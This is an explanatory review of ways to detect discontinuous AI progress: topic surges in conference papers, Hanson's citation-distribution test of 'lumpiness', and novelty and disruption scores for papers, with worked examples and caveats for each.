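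Prabhakaran and colleagues used only the first five years of data to predict whether a topic would rise or fall. They were right 72.1% of the time, compared with 56.1% for always guessing the more common outcome. However, they tested the method only on topics that turned out to rise or fall clearly. In physical chemistry, 329 of the 500 topics did neither, and a forecaster wouldn't know in advance which topics to leave out. They also note that 20 years is too short to study drastic changes such as paradigm shifts. None of the four fields is AI. The study is better evidence that framing is related to a topic's life cycle than that it can predict jumps.

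### Why a topic jumps

Researchers have good reasons to move quickly to methods that work, since they can try a new method themselves and will struggle to publish if they stay with a weaker one. Two examples in Hao's history fit this account. In 2012, a team led by Geoffrey Hinton used deep learning to win the ImageNet image-recognition competition by more than 10 percentage points, and neural networks then spread through computer vision and beyond. Reinforcement learning attracted few people for decades because it didn't work well, then took off after the program AlphaGo used it to beat a champion at the board game Go.

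The spread of language models into computer vision is further evidence that they are useful, because vision researchers had their own methods and little reason to adopt others unless they helped. Khanbayov and Kurban found no papers on large language models at the main vision conference before 2020, but the topic later entered the conference's all-time top ten. The findings of Prabhakaran and colleagues suggest a way to check for such use. If a new topic increasingly appears in the methods part of abstracts about other problems, researchers are probably using it as a tool.

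These examples were all found by starting from a known success and looking for a jump afterwards. They don't show how many impressive results had no visible effect on topics, or how many topics jumped without an impressive result. Hao's article also shows that past jumps only weakly predict the next one. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos told Hao that each decade had brought a new dominant technique, which implied that the era of deep learning might soon end. But by 2025 the largest topic at the five conferences was large language models, which are a form of deep learning.

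Imitation can produce the same curve. Researchers may join a topic because reviewers and employers are excited about it. *Changepoint Analysis of Topic Proportions in Temporal Text Data* (Bose and Mukherjee, 2021) found that the change points in its corpora often marked the surge or decline of a fashionable topic. Review papers can add to the rise. *Stop DDoS Attacking the Research Community with AI-Generated Survey Papers* (2025) reports that more than five largely redundant reviews of MCP, a standard for connecting language models to outside tools, appeared within a very short time. An analyst can remove reviews from the corpus and check whether a topic keeps its share for several years. Most new terms don't last that long. *Measuring scientific buzz* (2018) found that about 80% of AI keywords don't survive past their first year.

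The effect of funding on these rises is harder to separate out. *Mapping Topics and Topic Bursts in PNAS* (Mane and Börner, 2004), a study of a leading general science journal, links a rise in research on molecular sequences to money for the Human Genome Project. *Mapping the co-evolution of artificial intelligence, robotics, and the internet of things* (Börner, Scrivner and colleagues, 2020) applied Kleinberg's method to publications and to US National Science Foundation grants. Grants for the "internet of things" (everyday objects connected to the internet) spiked between 2013 and 2015, and papers on it rose sharply in 2014. Because the two rose so close together, their timing can't show whether the grants led to the papers or the same enthusiasm led to both.

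Renaming a topic can create a jump even when the research hasn't changed. Kleinberg found that "data" and "base" burst in the 1970s, largely because authors then wrote "database" as two words. In AI, "pre-trained language models" peaked in 2021 at ACL, the main conference on language processing, before the label "large language models" absorbed it. Papers with the new label at ACL rose from 5 in 2022 to 447 in 2025, a 90-fold increase, while the broader phrase "language model" grew only about elevenfold across all five conferences. These figures cover different sets of conferences, but they show why an analyst should count related names together and look for older labels that decline as a new one rises.

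Dividing by the total number of papers removes most of the effect of conference growth, but the mix of conferences also changed. ACL supplied 15% of the papers in 2017 and 23% in 2025, while the vision conference fell from 32% to 14%. This shift alone would have raised the overall share of language topics. Between 2022 and 2025, ACL's share of papers rose by about a fifth, far too little to explain the nearly fivefold rise in the share of language model papers. Calculating each topic's share within each conference avoids this problem.

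### How long papers take to follow an advance

Preprint topics can shift within months of a new model's release. *Monitoring Transformative Technological Convergence Through LLM-Extracted Semantic Entity Triple Graphs* (2025) finds a surge in language model topics on arXiv in early 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared. Language papers also spike around the major conferences each year, so the paper separates the long-term trend from this seasonal pattern. Without this step, an analyst could mistake a conference spike for a response to a new model.

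Topics take longer to surge in conference papers. An influential paper on diffusion models appeared in 2020, but the five conferences had only 128 papers on the topic in 2022, before reaching 757 in 2023. In the five cases that Khanbayov and Kurban examined, topics took one to three years, and about two on average, to go from first appearing at scale to surging across conferences. The delay from the original advance may be longer, because this measure starts when papers on the topic become noticeable. Börner and colleagues describe earlier work on four emerging fields, where new authors arrived first, papers then began to cite a wider range of disciplines, and keywords burst last. A count of authors who are new to a topic might therefore give an earlier signal than the keyword.

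It is reasonable to expect a lag of a few months for preprints and one to three years for conference papers, but these ranges are based on a handful of successful topics. The starting date also needs checking. Hao dates AlphaGo's victory over the world champion to October 2015, but that match was against the European champion. AlphaGo's developer, DeepMind, didn't announce the result until January 2016, so other researchers couldn't have responded before then.

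A long window makes it easy to find a cause for any jump. If AI research produces one widely praised result a year, every topic surge will have about three such results in the three years before it. The longest acceptable delay between a result and a surge is therefore one of the criteria to fix before looking at the series.

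## Using citation distributions to test whether AI advances are unusually large

The number of papers on a topic shows how many researchers followed an advance, but not how large the advance was compared with others in its field. Robin Hanson proposed using citations to measure this. His proposal came out of an argument with Eliezer Yudkowsky about AlphaGo Zero, a version of DeepMind's Go program that learned without studying human play.

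### What one impressive program can prove

In his earlier debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson argued that accumulated knowledge and specialised components matter more than a system's basic design. He thought many companies would develop these components and sell them to each other, so no single laboratory would get far ahead. In October 2017, Yudkowsky argued in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* that the new program counted against this view. ("Foom" is a nickname for one AI system suddenly outgrowing the rest of the world.)

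AlphaGo Zero used none of the knowledge of Go that people had built up over centuries. It reached a superhuman level after three days of playing against itself and beat the versions that had learned from human games. It was also simpler, with one neural network instead of two. In about two years, Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being far stronger than any human. Yudkowsky had expected gains that fast mainly from systems that improve themselves, but AlphaGo Zero did not rely on self-improvement. He acknowledged that Go is a closed game suited to self-play and that the program was not a general AI.

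Hanson argued in a March 2018 post on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that one big gain in AI shouldn't much change anyone's estimate of how the sizes of AI gains are distributed, just as one huge earthquake shouldn't much change the estimate for earthquakes. Research on innovation has found that most of the value comes from many small improvements, and he thought computer science had followed the same pattern so far. In his 2019 interview with AI Impacts, he accepted that AlphaGo was a lump but said it was no larger than others from the previous 70 years of computing.

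Hanson added that two big lumps in a row would be stronger evidence, which a simple example supports. Suppose giant advances occur at random times, averaging one per decade in an ordinary field and three in a lumpy one. The chance of at least one in a decade is 63% in the ordinary field and 95% in the lumpy one, so seeing at least one favours the lumpy explanation by only 1.5 to 1. The chances of at least two are 26% and 80%, so seeing at least two favours it by 3 to 1.

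This answers only part of Yudkowsky's argument, which was also about how the program worked. If a simple design can replace centuries of specialised knowledge in one domain, it might do so in others, and we can't test that by counting large advances.

Yudkowsky had also asked what would change Hanson's mind, short of the world ending. Hanson's post answers that larger advances attract more citations, so if machine learning is unusually lumpy, a few papers should hold an unusually large share of its citations. He thought there was already enough data to check this, even if the lumpiness had begun only five years earlier. He expected machine learning to look much like other fields.

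### The curve that many fields share

Hanson took the baseline for this test from an article in *Science* reporting that citations follow nearly the same curve in most disciplines. Radicchi, Fortunato and Castellano (*Universality of citation distributions*, 2008) had already found this pattern in 14 fields, using papers published mainly in 1999.

Raw citation counts differ greatly between fields. The average 1999 paper had 38.7 citations in developmental biology and 5.65 in aerospace engineering. Radicchi and colleagues therefore divided each paper's citations by the average for its field and year. An aerospace paper with 20 citations scores 3.5, more than a developmental biology paper with 100, which scores 2.6.

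After this adjustment, the fields had nearly the same distribution. It was close to lognormal, so the logarithms of the counts roughly follow a bell curve. Since the average normalised count is always 1, the log-variance σ² (the variance of the natural logarithms) is enough to describe the whole curve. A higher log-variance means that a few papers receive a larger share of the citations. The best single value for all the fields was 1.3, and the individual fields ranged from 1.0 to 1.8. Cybernetics, the only computing field in the set, was at 1.3.

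*Universality of citation distributions and its explanation* (2020) traces the shared curve to "fitness", a paper's appeal to the researchers who might cite it. Fitness has nearly the same distribution in physics, economics and mathematics. The paper also finds that the curve holds for papers from the same discipline and year several years after publication, but not many years after publication or when comparing journals.

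*Universality of citation distributions revisited* (Waltman, van Eck and van Raan, 2011) found more exceptions in a larger check of about 750,000 papers in 184 fields. Across all fields combined, 10% of papers had a normalised citation count above 2.36. If the distribution were universal, the share of papers above that count would be close to 10% in every field, and random variation would put about 13 fields below 9% or above 11%. The actual number was 55. Fields that deviated in 1999 had usually deviated the same way in 1994, so chance can't explain most of the differences. Leaving out uncited papers, as Radicchi and colleagues had done, reduced the number to 23 of 176 fields, with about 14 expected.

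Two of the original researchers later revised the claim themselves. Radicchi and Castellano (2012), in *A reverse engineering approach to the suppression of citation biases*, compared 172 subject categories with all fields combined, using the equation

c′ = a × c^α

Here c is a citation count in the combined data, and c′ is the count at the same rank within one category. Dividing by the average can correct for the factor a, which reflects how heavily researchers in the category cite each other, but not for the exponent α, which reflects the spread. Most categories had an α near 0.85, but software engineering's was 1.19 in 1999 and stayed between 1.04 and 1.32 over almost 30 years. Hanson's premise that citation lumpiness is constant across fields is therefore a good approximation for many fields, but probably a poor one for at least one part of computer science.

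### How much the top papers hold

If citations are lognormal, the share held by the most-cited papers depends only on the log-variance. Miura and Sakata (2025), in *From Rapid Release to Reinforced Elite*, derive a formula for the share held by the less-cited papers. Subtracting that from 1 gives

share held by the top papers = Φ(σ − z)

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and z is the cutoff for the chosen top fraction, which is 2.33 for the top 1%. A log-variance of 1.3 gives a σ of 1.14, so Φ(1.14 − 2.33) is about 12%.

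| Log-variance | Held by top 1% of papers | Held by top 10% | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 9% | 39% | 0.52 |
| 1.3 | 12% | 44% | 0.58 |
| 1.8 | 16% | 52% | 0.66 |
| 2.0 | 18% | 55% | 0.68 |

In a field with 1,000 papers and 10,000 citations, the ten most-cited papers would average about 118 citations each at a log-variance of 1.3 and 181 at 2.0. The Gini coefficient is 0 if every paper has the same number of citations and approaches 1 if one paper has them all. For a lognormal curve it equals 2Φ(σ ÷ √2) − 1. (Miura and Sakata print it as Φ(σ ÷ √2), which would wrongly give 0.5 for perfect equality.)

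Real data roughly match the table. Bornmann and Leydesdorff (2016), in *Skewness of citation impact data and covariates of citation distributions*, found that the top 10% of papers accounted for nearly half of the citation impact in 2010. The share ranged from 40.6% in agricultural sciences to 68.5% in the humanities. Few people would say the humanities advance mainly through giant discoveries, so high concentration alone is weak evidence of lumpy progress.

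Uncited papers can make citations as concentrated as a few exceptional papers would. Suppose the cited papers in a field have a log-variance of 1.3, but half of all its papers have no citations. The top 1% of all papers are then the top 2% of the cited ones, and they receive 18% of the citations. The top 1% would receive the same share in a field with a log-variance of 2.0 and no uncited papers.

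Counting the papers above a threshold can miss a real difference in spread. At the threshold of 2.36 that Waltman and colleagues used, 9.3% of papers are above it in a lognormal field with a log-variance of 1.3, and 9.4% in a field with a log-variance of 2.0. The second field's top papers have more citations, but there are hardly more of them. The check can therefore show that fields differ, but a field that passes it could still have citations much more unevenly distributed than the rest.

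### Running the test

A researcher could run Hanson's test on machine learning in six steps:

1. Choose the field and the publication years before looking at any citations. The corpus might be every paper from the main machine learning conferences in one year.
2. Count each paper's citations over the same number of years. Waltman and colleagues found that fields differed much more after three years than after ten, while five years was only slightly worse than ten.
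3. Divide each count by the average for its field and year.
4. Fit a lognormal curve to the cited papers, and report the share of uncited papers separately.
5. Do the same for other fields and for earlier years of machine learning.
6. Examine the extreme tail separately, because a curve that fits most papers may fit the top few badly.

Step 3 does not change the log-variance of a single year's papers, because dividing every count by the same number leaves their ratios unchanged. It matters when a sample combines several years. If half of the papers average four times as many citations as the other half, combining them without normalising raises the log-variance from 1.3 to about 1.8, even though neither half is unusual.

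With 1,000 cited papers, the margin of error on a log-variance of 1.3 is about 0.1, easily small enough to distinguish 1.3 from 2.0. The share of citations held by the top 1% is much less certain because it depends on ten papers. It would be reasonable to decide in advance to call machine learning unusually lumpy if its log-variance is clearly above 1.8, the highest value in the original 14 fields, and also above its own earlier level.

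The waiting time is a serious limitation for forecasters. If citations are counted over five years, including the year of publication, a test run in late 2026 can only use papers published through 2021. Papers from 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT appeared, can't be tested until the end of 2027.

### Published figures for computer science

A brief search found no study that had run this test on machine learning papers, but the search was too limited to rule one out. Published figures for computer science as a whole allow a rough version of the test.

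*The skewness of computer science* (Franceschet, 2009) covers citations to about 18,000 computer science papers from 1999, including AI papers. The fitted σ was 1.25 for journal papers and 1.18 for conference papers, or log-variances of 1.6 and 1.4. Both are within the range for other fields, so the main body of computer science didn't look unusually lumpy at the time.

The conference papers show why the tail needs a separate check. The fitted curve implies an average of 7.3 citations per cited paper, but the actual average was 9.8, so the curve underestimates total citations by about a quarter. One paper had 2,707 citations, or 7% of the total for all 9,013 conference papers, while the most-cited journal paper had less than 1% of the journal total.

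Franceschet found that the top 3% to 4% of papers follow a power law, in which the number of papers with at least x citations is proportional to x^(1−α). (This α is unrelated to the earlier exponent.) A lower α means a heavier tail, and α was 2.80 for journals and 2.38 for conferences. About 1.6% of the journal papers in the tail should therefore have at least ten times as many citations as the tail's starting point, compared with 4.2% of the conference papers. Conferences had more extreme top papers even though citations varied less among their ordinary cited papers, so comparing only the log-variances would wrongly suggest that journals had the more extreme top papers.

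The software engineering result points to a wider spread. If a typical field has an α of 0.85 and a log-variance of 1.3, an α of 1.19 implies a log-variance of about 1.3 × (1.19 ÷ 0.85)², or 2.5. The top 1% of papers would then hold 23% of the citations. Some of the extra spread may come from uncited papers, which Franceschet's lognormal fits can't include. Since software engineering already had a wide spread decades ago, a high value for machine learning today would not by itself indicate a change, so the comparison with the field's own past in step 5 is essential.

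*Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* provides the best available evidence on recent change. Lu, Bao and colleagues calculated the concentration of citations to computer science papers in each calendar year. The Gini coefficient rose from 0.60 to a peak of 0.69 after 2017 and then fell slightly. If the citations were lognormal, their log-variance would have risen from about 1.4 to 2.1, and the share held by the top 1% of papers from 13% to 19%. Hanson's test should look for a change of about this size.

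But this result doesn't clearly support the lumpy view. The figures combine papers of all ages, and the example of two unequal halves shows how much that can add to the spread. If researchers in a growing field increasingly cite the same classics, the Gini coefficient rises even if new advances are no larger than before. AI also grew from 40% to over 55% of computer science papers between 2017 and 2025, so the mix of subfields changed. Concentration may have risen in other fields too, but there is no matching series for comparison.

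The timing doesn't clearly tie the rise to a single advance either. The rise starts in 2017, the year researchers introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. A paper from that year could hardly have collected enough citations by December to change the whole field's distribution. The published curve is a three-year rolling average, which may make the rise appear to start early. The result is a good reason to run the test on papers grouped by publication year, but only weak evidence that machine learning has become lumpier.

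### Do citations measure the size of an advance?

In a note added to his post, Hanson raised an objection to his own argument: researchers may cite advances according to their rank within the field, whatever their size. The best advance might be slightly larger than the second best in one field and fifty times larger in another, but the citations would look identical if researchers in both fields cited the best one 60 times and the second best 20 times. Hanson considered this unlikely and wanted clear evidence that real lumpiness varies between fields.

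This objection is more serious than Hanson allowed, because if it is right, we would expect to see the same regularity he relied on. If citations have nearly the same spread in every field, either advances are about equally lumpy in most fields or citations don't reflect the differences. Hanson came close to accepting the objection in the 2019 interview, where he said lumpiness might vary between fields in some more fundamental sense. To settle the question, researchers would need to find fields where they can measure the size of advances directly, such as by performance records, and check whether the fields with lumpier advances have more concentrated citations.

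Papers that are already well cited also attract more citations. If the chance of a new citation is proportional to the number a paper already has, a paper with 20 citations is twice as likely to get the next one as an equally good paper with 10, so early luck can grow into a large gap. Comparing fields would cancel out this effect if it were equally strong in all of them, but AI researchers rely heavily on preprints, where citations are more unequal.

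Miura and Sakata compared preprints from 2015 to 2019 with journals of similar subject, age and average citations. Citations were more unequal among the preprints in all 17 subject groups. Existing popularity didn't explain the gap, since its effect was no stronger for preprints than for journals. Author reputation mattered more. Researchers whose journal papers were in the top 10% for citation impact had an even larger advantage over other authors in preprints. Citations could therefore become more concentrated when a field moves to preprints, because readers rely more on famous names. Bold wording may also concentrate citations, since strongly worded papers tend to have more of them.

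Papers that introduce a widely used method, dataset or piece of software are another problem. Every researcher who uses the tool may cite the paper, even if the tool was only a small improvement on the previous one. Other fields have such papers too, so they bias the comparison only if machine learning has more of them or cites them more heavily. A researcher can check this by labelling the top 1% of papers in each field by type and repeating the test without the tool papers. This would also remove some real advances, because an important new AI design is often a tool as well. The disruption index, which is based on whether later papers that cite a work also cite its sources, still depends on citing habits.

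### Secret work, thresholds and patents

Several readers of Hanson's post objected that companies keep their most important work secret. Hanson replied on Overcoming Bias that people who called progress in machine learning rapid or lumpy were pointing to published results, so those results should be enough for the test. That is a fair answer to an argument based on AlphaGo Zero, but a weaker guide to the future, because advances kept inside a company receive no citations and most of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed expect organisations to keep more of their advanced systems for internal use.

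A reader also suggested that AI might improve in the ordinary way until it can improve itself, and then take off. In that case, normal citation patterns would only show that AI hadn't yet reached that point. The test can't rule this out, because it measures past research, but it can address the narrower claim that AlphaGo Zero was already a sign of unusual lumpiness.

Small advances may also add up to a sudden jump. One of the comments gives the example of the first atomic bomb, where many improvements individually added nothing to the explosive yield but together took it from zero to 22 kilotons. *Lumpiness*, on Issa Rice's wiki, describes the same possibility for AI, where most insights barely improve a system until one of them supplies a missing part. If ten equally important papers each supply one necessary part, they may be cited equally even though performance jumps when the tenth appears.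 Hanson's test measures the lumpiness of research contributions, so even a clear negative result wouldn't rule out a discontinuity in what AI systems can do.

The wiki also questions whether a sudden takeoff would require AI progress to be lumpier than progress in other fields. Hanson says the most-cited papers receive a relatively small fraction of all citations. That is a reasonable description of the top 1% of papers, which receive 12% of citations, but less so of the top 10%, which receive nearly half. A laboratory that made one of the rare large advances might get well ahead of its rivals even if such advances were no more common in AI than in other fields.

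In another note added to the post, Hanson suggested testing whether the value and citations of patents are more unequal in AI than in other subjects. Using value could avoid the rank problem, because the data would show when one patent is worth a thousand times as much as another. But a patent's value also depends on market size and on how well its owner can keep competitors out, so a modest improvement to a popular product could look like a very large advance. A researcher would also have to repeat the comparison under several definitions of an AI patent, since the four that Hötte and colleagues applied agreed on so few patents.

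## Scoring papers for novelty and disruption

Citation counts show how much researchers use a paper, but not whether its ideas were new or what they replaced. Several scores are meant to measure novelty or disruption using a paper's references, its vocabulary or the citing habits of later authors, without relying on the paper's claims of novelty. These scores don't measure how much performance improved, so a high score is at most indirect evidence of a jump in performance.

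### Unusual combinations of references

Uzzi and colleagues introduced the best-known novelty score in 2013. It treats a new idea as an unusual combination of old ones, with the journals in a paper's reference list standing in for the ideas. Zhao and Zhang (2025), in *A Review on the Novelty Measurements of Academic Papers*, explain the steps. A program lists every pair of journals among the references and counts how often papers cite that pair together. It compares this with the count that chance would produce, which it estimates by shuffling reference lists at random:

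z = (observed count − expected count) ÷ standard deviation of the expected count

Suppose papers would cite two journals together 100 times by chance, with a standard deviation of 10. If they actually do so 160 times, z is 6 and the pair is conventional. If they do so 70 times, z is −3 and the pair is unusual. A paper's score is the 10th percentile of its pairs' z values. A paper that cites 20 journals has 190 pairs, so about 19 unusual ones are enough to make it look novel, even if the rest are conventional.

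Zhao and Zhang cite a 2020 test that found Uzzi's score overlaps with interdisciplinarity, but a paper can combine distant fields without containing a new idea. For example, a paper that uses a standard image classifier to spot crop disease would cite both computer vision and farming journals and could score as novel. A paper introducing a new neural network design could look conventional if it cites only the usual machine learning conferences.

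### New word pairs and distant texts

Other scores use the text. One is the share of a paper's keyword pairs that no paper in the field has used together in the previous five years. A paper with five keywords has ten pairs, so three new pairs give it a score of 30%. Renaming an old topic raises this score because every pair that includes the new label is new at first. AI researchers did this when they adopted the label "large language models".

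Embedding measures depend less on exact wording. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model assigns to a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The distance between two texts is usually 1 minus their cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. A paper's novelty is its distance from the most similar earlier paper, so a similarity of 0.9 gives a novelty of 0.1.

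A language model can also measure how unexpected each word is. Wang (2024), in *A Content-Based Novelty Measure for Scholarly Publications*, trained a small model on Wikipedia and calculated

surprisal = −log₂(probability of the word)

After a passage on quantum physics, the model gave "low" (as in "low temperature") a probability of 17%, or 2.58 bits of surprisal. It gave "room" 5%, or 4.42 bits, which fits with room-temperature quantum experiments being much harder. Wang then scored 80 papers about identifying authors from their writing. The 25 that three experts unanimously called novel had higher average surprisal than the rest. But of the eight high-scoring papers that the experts did not consider novel, two were full of mathematical formulas and another had nonstandard grammar, so unusual writing can raise a paper's score even when its ideas are not novel.

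### The disruption index

The disruption index uses later citations to estimate whether a paper replaced the work it built on. Funk and Owen-Smith devised it for patents in 2017, and other researchers adapted it to science. Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *The Disruption Index Measures Displacement*, give the formula as

D = (i − j) ÷ (i + j + k)

- i is the number of later papers that cite the focal paper (the one being scored) but none of its references.
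- j is the number that cite both the focal paper and at least one of its references.
- k is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the focal paper.

The disruption score runs from −1 to 1. Suppose 60 papers cite the focal paper but not its sources, 20 cite it along with its sources, and 20 cite only its sources. The score is (60 − 20) ÷ 100, or 0.4.

Deleting the focal paper's reference list from the database makes the 20 papers that cited both it and its sources appear to cite only the focal paper, so i rises to 80 and j falls to 0. The program can no longer identify the sources, so k is also 0. The score becomes 80 ÷ 80, or 1, the highest possible, although the papers' actual citations have not changed. The table shows two other changes to the same record.

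| Reference list in the database | i | j | k | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 60 | 20 | 20 | 0.40 |
| Half missing | 70 | 10 | 10 | 0.67 |
| All missing | 80 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Complete, plus one reference to a popular tool | 40 | 40 | 120 | 0.00 |

In the last row, the focal paper also cites a widely used piece of software. Twenty of the papers that previously counted towards i cite that software too, and so do 100 papers that cite neither the focal paper nor its other sources. Adding this one routine reference reduces the score to zero. This is a particular problem in AI, where many papers cite the same few tools.

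Lin and colleagues show that a paper's disruption score depends mainly on its most-cited reference. To score well, a paper has to attract more citations than that reference, and only about 1% do. They conclude that the index measures whether a new answer to a question displaced an old one. For example, Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.96, and its most-cited reference is a rival model that turned out to be wrong.

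Like Hanson's citation test, the index may reflect an advance's rank rather than its size. A method that is 1% better than its predecessor can replace it as completely as one that is 50% better.

### Are papers becoming less disruptive?

In *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (2023), Park, Leahey and Funk reported a steady fall in disruption over about six decades. In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024), Holst and colleagues responded that missing references caused much of the fall. According to Lin and colleagues, removing records without references made the decline much smaller in the data Holst and colleagues used.

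Suppose papers with complete records score 0 on average in every decade. In the earliest decade, 10% of records have no references and therefore score 1. In the latest decade, only 1% do. The average falls from 0.10 to 0.01, even though the papers are no less disruptive.

Park and colleagues answered in 2025 that the decline they reported remains after excluding records without references. Lin and colleagues, who advocate the index and so are not neutral, side with them. Lin's group says the critique's data had about three times as many such records as the original study, because it mixed journal articles with book chapters and other works that often list no references.

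Excluding records without references does not fix two other problems. A database may be missing only part of a paper's reference list, which raised the score to 0.67 in the example, and reference lists may have grown longer, which tends to lower scores. The decline in scores is therefore weak evidence that science produces fewer breakthroughs.

### What counts as a breakthrough under each score

| Score | Paper with the highest score | Earliest date | Likely false alarm |
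|---|---|---|---|
| Reference pairs | Cites journals that rarely appear together | Publication | Routine use of a method in a distant field |
| Word pairs | Combines terms that nobody has combined recently | Publication | A new name for an old idea |
| Embedding distance | Has text unlike any earlier paper | Publication | An odd topic or unusual writing |
| Disruption | Later authors cite it without its sources | Years later | Missing references |

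A paper can be disruptive by one score and conventional by another. Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers, which laid the foundation for modern computing, has a disruption score of 0.71. But Li, Lin and Wu (2025) point out in *Innovation by Displacement* that all seven of its references were standard works in mathematics and logic, so it would count as conventional by Uzzi's score.

Li, Lin and Wu compared novelty and disruption scores across 41 million journal articles from 1965 to 2024 and found a negative correlation. They think this is because combining distant ideas usually creates something different, while displacing an idea requires doing the same job better. For example, a microwave oven with a built-in television would be novel, but it wouldn't replace ordinary microwaves or televisions.

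Part of the correlation may come from the length of reference lists. A longer list contains more pairs of references and gives later papers more chances to cite one of the same references, which lowers the disruption score. To rule out differences between papers, Li, Lin and Wu compared two versions of the same work, such as a conference paper and the later journal article, in 2,461 cases. In one case, the list grew from 11 references to 47, so this comparison also needs to adjust for length.

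### Comparing the scores with expert judgement

Lin and colleagues tested the disruption index with a survey in which 20 scientists made 190 nominations of disruptive or consolidating papers. The papers nominated as disruptive scored an average of 0.21, compared with −0.011 for the consolidating ones. A randomly chosen disruptive paper had an 83% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen consolidating one. This is a good result, but the test was easy because the scientists could pick famous, clear-cut cases with years of hindsight.

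The scores of individual papers are less reliable than this suggests. Lin and colleagues list scores that average 0.49 for nine landmark papers chosen by the journal *Nature*. *Innovation by Displacement*, by the same three researchers, gives an average of 0.15 for the same nine papers. Both averages are high, but a forecaster who set a threshold of 0.3 would get opposite answers from them.

Novelty scores have a weaker record. Zhao and Zhang reviewed 37 publications and found no agreed set of papers whose novelty is known, so researchers often check a new score against older scores or citation counts. Direct tests have had mixed results. In one test they describe, distances between the titles of a paper's references matched scientists' own ratings of new theories, phenomena and materials, but not of new methods. This seriously limits the measure's use in AI, where many of the best-known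 papers introduce methods.

In a larger comparison, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (*Measuring the Novelty of Biomedical Papers*, 2026) scored each paper by the share of its subject-term pairs that are far apart in meaning, as measured in a medical classification and in a network of terms that appear together. They compared 874 papers that experts on a recommendation site had tagged as novel in some way, each matched with an untagged paper from the same journal issue and discipline with the same number of authors. The tagged papers scored 0.138 on average and the untagged ones 0.135.

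That gap is not statistically significant, and it is tiny compared with the variation among papers. If the scores follow bell curves, a tagged paper would score higher than its match about 51% of the time. Papers tagged "interesting hypothesis" averaged 0.157, compared with 0.135 for their matches, which raises the chance to about 56%. Some untagged papers may also be novel, which would shrink the gap.

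Zhao and colleagues conclude that their score fits expert judgement well, partly because every tag was significantly linked to it under a stricter definition of a distant pair. But they repeated the matching five times and combined the results, so each tagged paper appears five times in the analysis, which probably makes the links look more certain than they are. Uzzi's score did worse, and its link to "new finding", the most common tag, was in the wrong direction. Neither score is accurate enough to identify individual breakthroughs.

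### Testing scores without expert labels

Expert ratings can also mislead. In 2022 and 2023, ICLR asked its reviewers to rate the novelty of each paper. Liu and Zhai (2026), in *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics*, found that the papers reviewers agreed were most or least novel matched the accept and reject decisions at least 93.5% of the time. The scores from RAG-Novelty, a language-model system, had a correlation of 0.69 with the technical novelty ratings, but the correlation disappeared among accepted papers alone, so the system had probably been detecting overall quality.

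Liu and Zhai's benchmark avoids ratings by changing the earlier work with which a system compares a paper. It has three axioms, or rules that any sensible novelty score should follow:

1. The score should fall when the comparison papers cover more of the paper's content.
2. It should rise when they become less relevant.
3. It should fall when they come from a later period.

They tested eight scoring systems on AI papers, and two others on the first axiom only. The table shows how often the scores from four of the systems moved in the right direction on three of the tests. A tie counts as a failure.

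| System | Add an exact copy | Add a quarter of the paper's claims, reworded | Replace the newest earlier papers with later ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding distance to the nearest paper | 100% | 66% | 42% |
| NovaScore, which checks claims one by one | 73% | 43% | 31% |
| AI Scientist judge, a language model with literature search | 70% | 50% | 40% |
| RAG-Novelty | 28% | 24% | 17% |

Embedding distance detects copies almost perfectly but is much worse at detecting the same claims when they are scattered across several papers. Liu and Zhai also collected 197 real cases in which a reviewer had named an earlier work that undercut a paper's novelty. Adding that work to the comparison lowered the paper's embedding-based novelty score in only 25% of them.

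The last column matters most for finding discontinuities. A paper ahead of its time should look novel compared with earlier work and less novel compared with later work that adopted its ideas. No system reliably showed this pattern, so we can't tell from a high score whether a paper was ahead of its time or just unusual.

### Is the literature becoming less original?

In *More of the same?*, Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026) examined 26,400 full papers from 2015 to 2025 in eight fields, including machine learning. For each field and year, they compared 300 papers with 3,000 from the previous five years. If the comparison set were not a fixed size, each passage would be more likely to have a match as the literature grew.

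The study divided papers into passages of 160 words or numbers. Two passages matched if their embeddings had a cosine similarity of at least 0.84, they shared at least six specific terms but no run of five identical words, and their papers had no author in common. The share of text with a match averaged 0.432% from 2015 to 2020 and reached 1.343% in 2025, about three times as much. In machine learning, the increase was 2.8-fold after removing generic passages.

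Doron-Arad and Mossel stress that they measured how distinctive the text is, not how new the ideas are. They found that pairs of passages stating essentially the same scientific idea became over five times as common, but a paper can repeat an idea in its background section and still make an original contribution. Writing tools may explain some of the increase but are unlikely to have started it, because the best-fitting start date is 2021, before ChatGPT appeared.

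The apparent fall in originality doesn't show that large advances have become rarer, because a large advance could itself cause it. If one breakthrough led thousands of researchers to work on the same method, their papers would probably resemble each other more.

### Scores for well-known AI papers

Few disruption scores have been published for famous AI papers. *Citations Are Late* (Ustyuzhanin, Trofimova and Zuenko, 2026) reports scores for BERT, an influential language model based on the Transformer, and for the paper by Bahdanau and colleagues that introduced attention, a way for a language system to focus on the relevant parts of a text. The table compares these with scores from Lin and colleagues. The data and citation periods differ, so only large differences in score mean much.

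| Work | Disruption score |
|---|---|
| Structure of DNA (1953) | 0.96 |
| Latent Dirichlet allocation, a machine learning method for finding topics (2003) | 0.42 |
| Attention in translation (Bahdanau and colleagues) | 0.10 |
| Average for Nobel Prize-winning papers | 0.1 |
| Human genome paper | −0.017 |
| BERT | −0.06 |

Ustyuzhanin and colleagues describe the two AI scores as small, but the attention paper's score matches the Nobel average. BERT's negative score means that later authors usually cite it together with its sources. Researchers who consider BERT a breakthrough might disagree with the index. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026), for instance, uses BERT as a model example of a disruptive paper in its instructions to an AI judge.

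The Transformer paper has no usable score in OpenAlex, the database that Ustyuzhanin and colleagues used, because its record there is fragmented. *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (2024) ranks it third in a list of "citation-disruptive" AI papers, but the list omits individual scores. Adam, a standard method for training neural networks, is first and the software library PyTorch is fifth, so papers seem to rank highly for introducing useful tools as well as new ideas. A brief search found no published disruption score for AlexNet.

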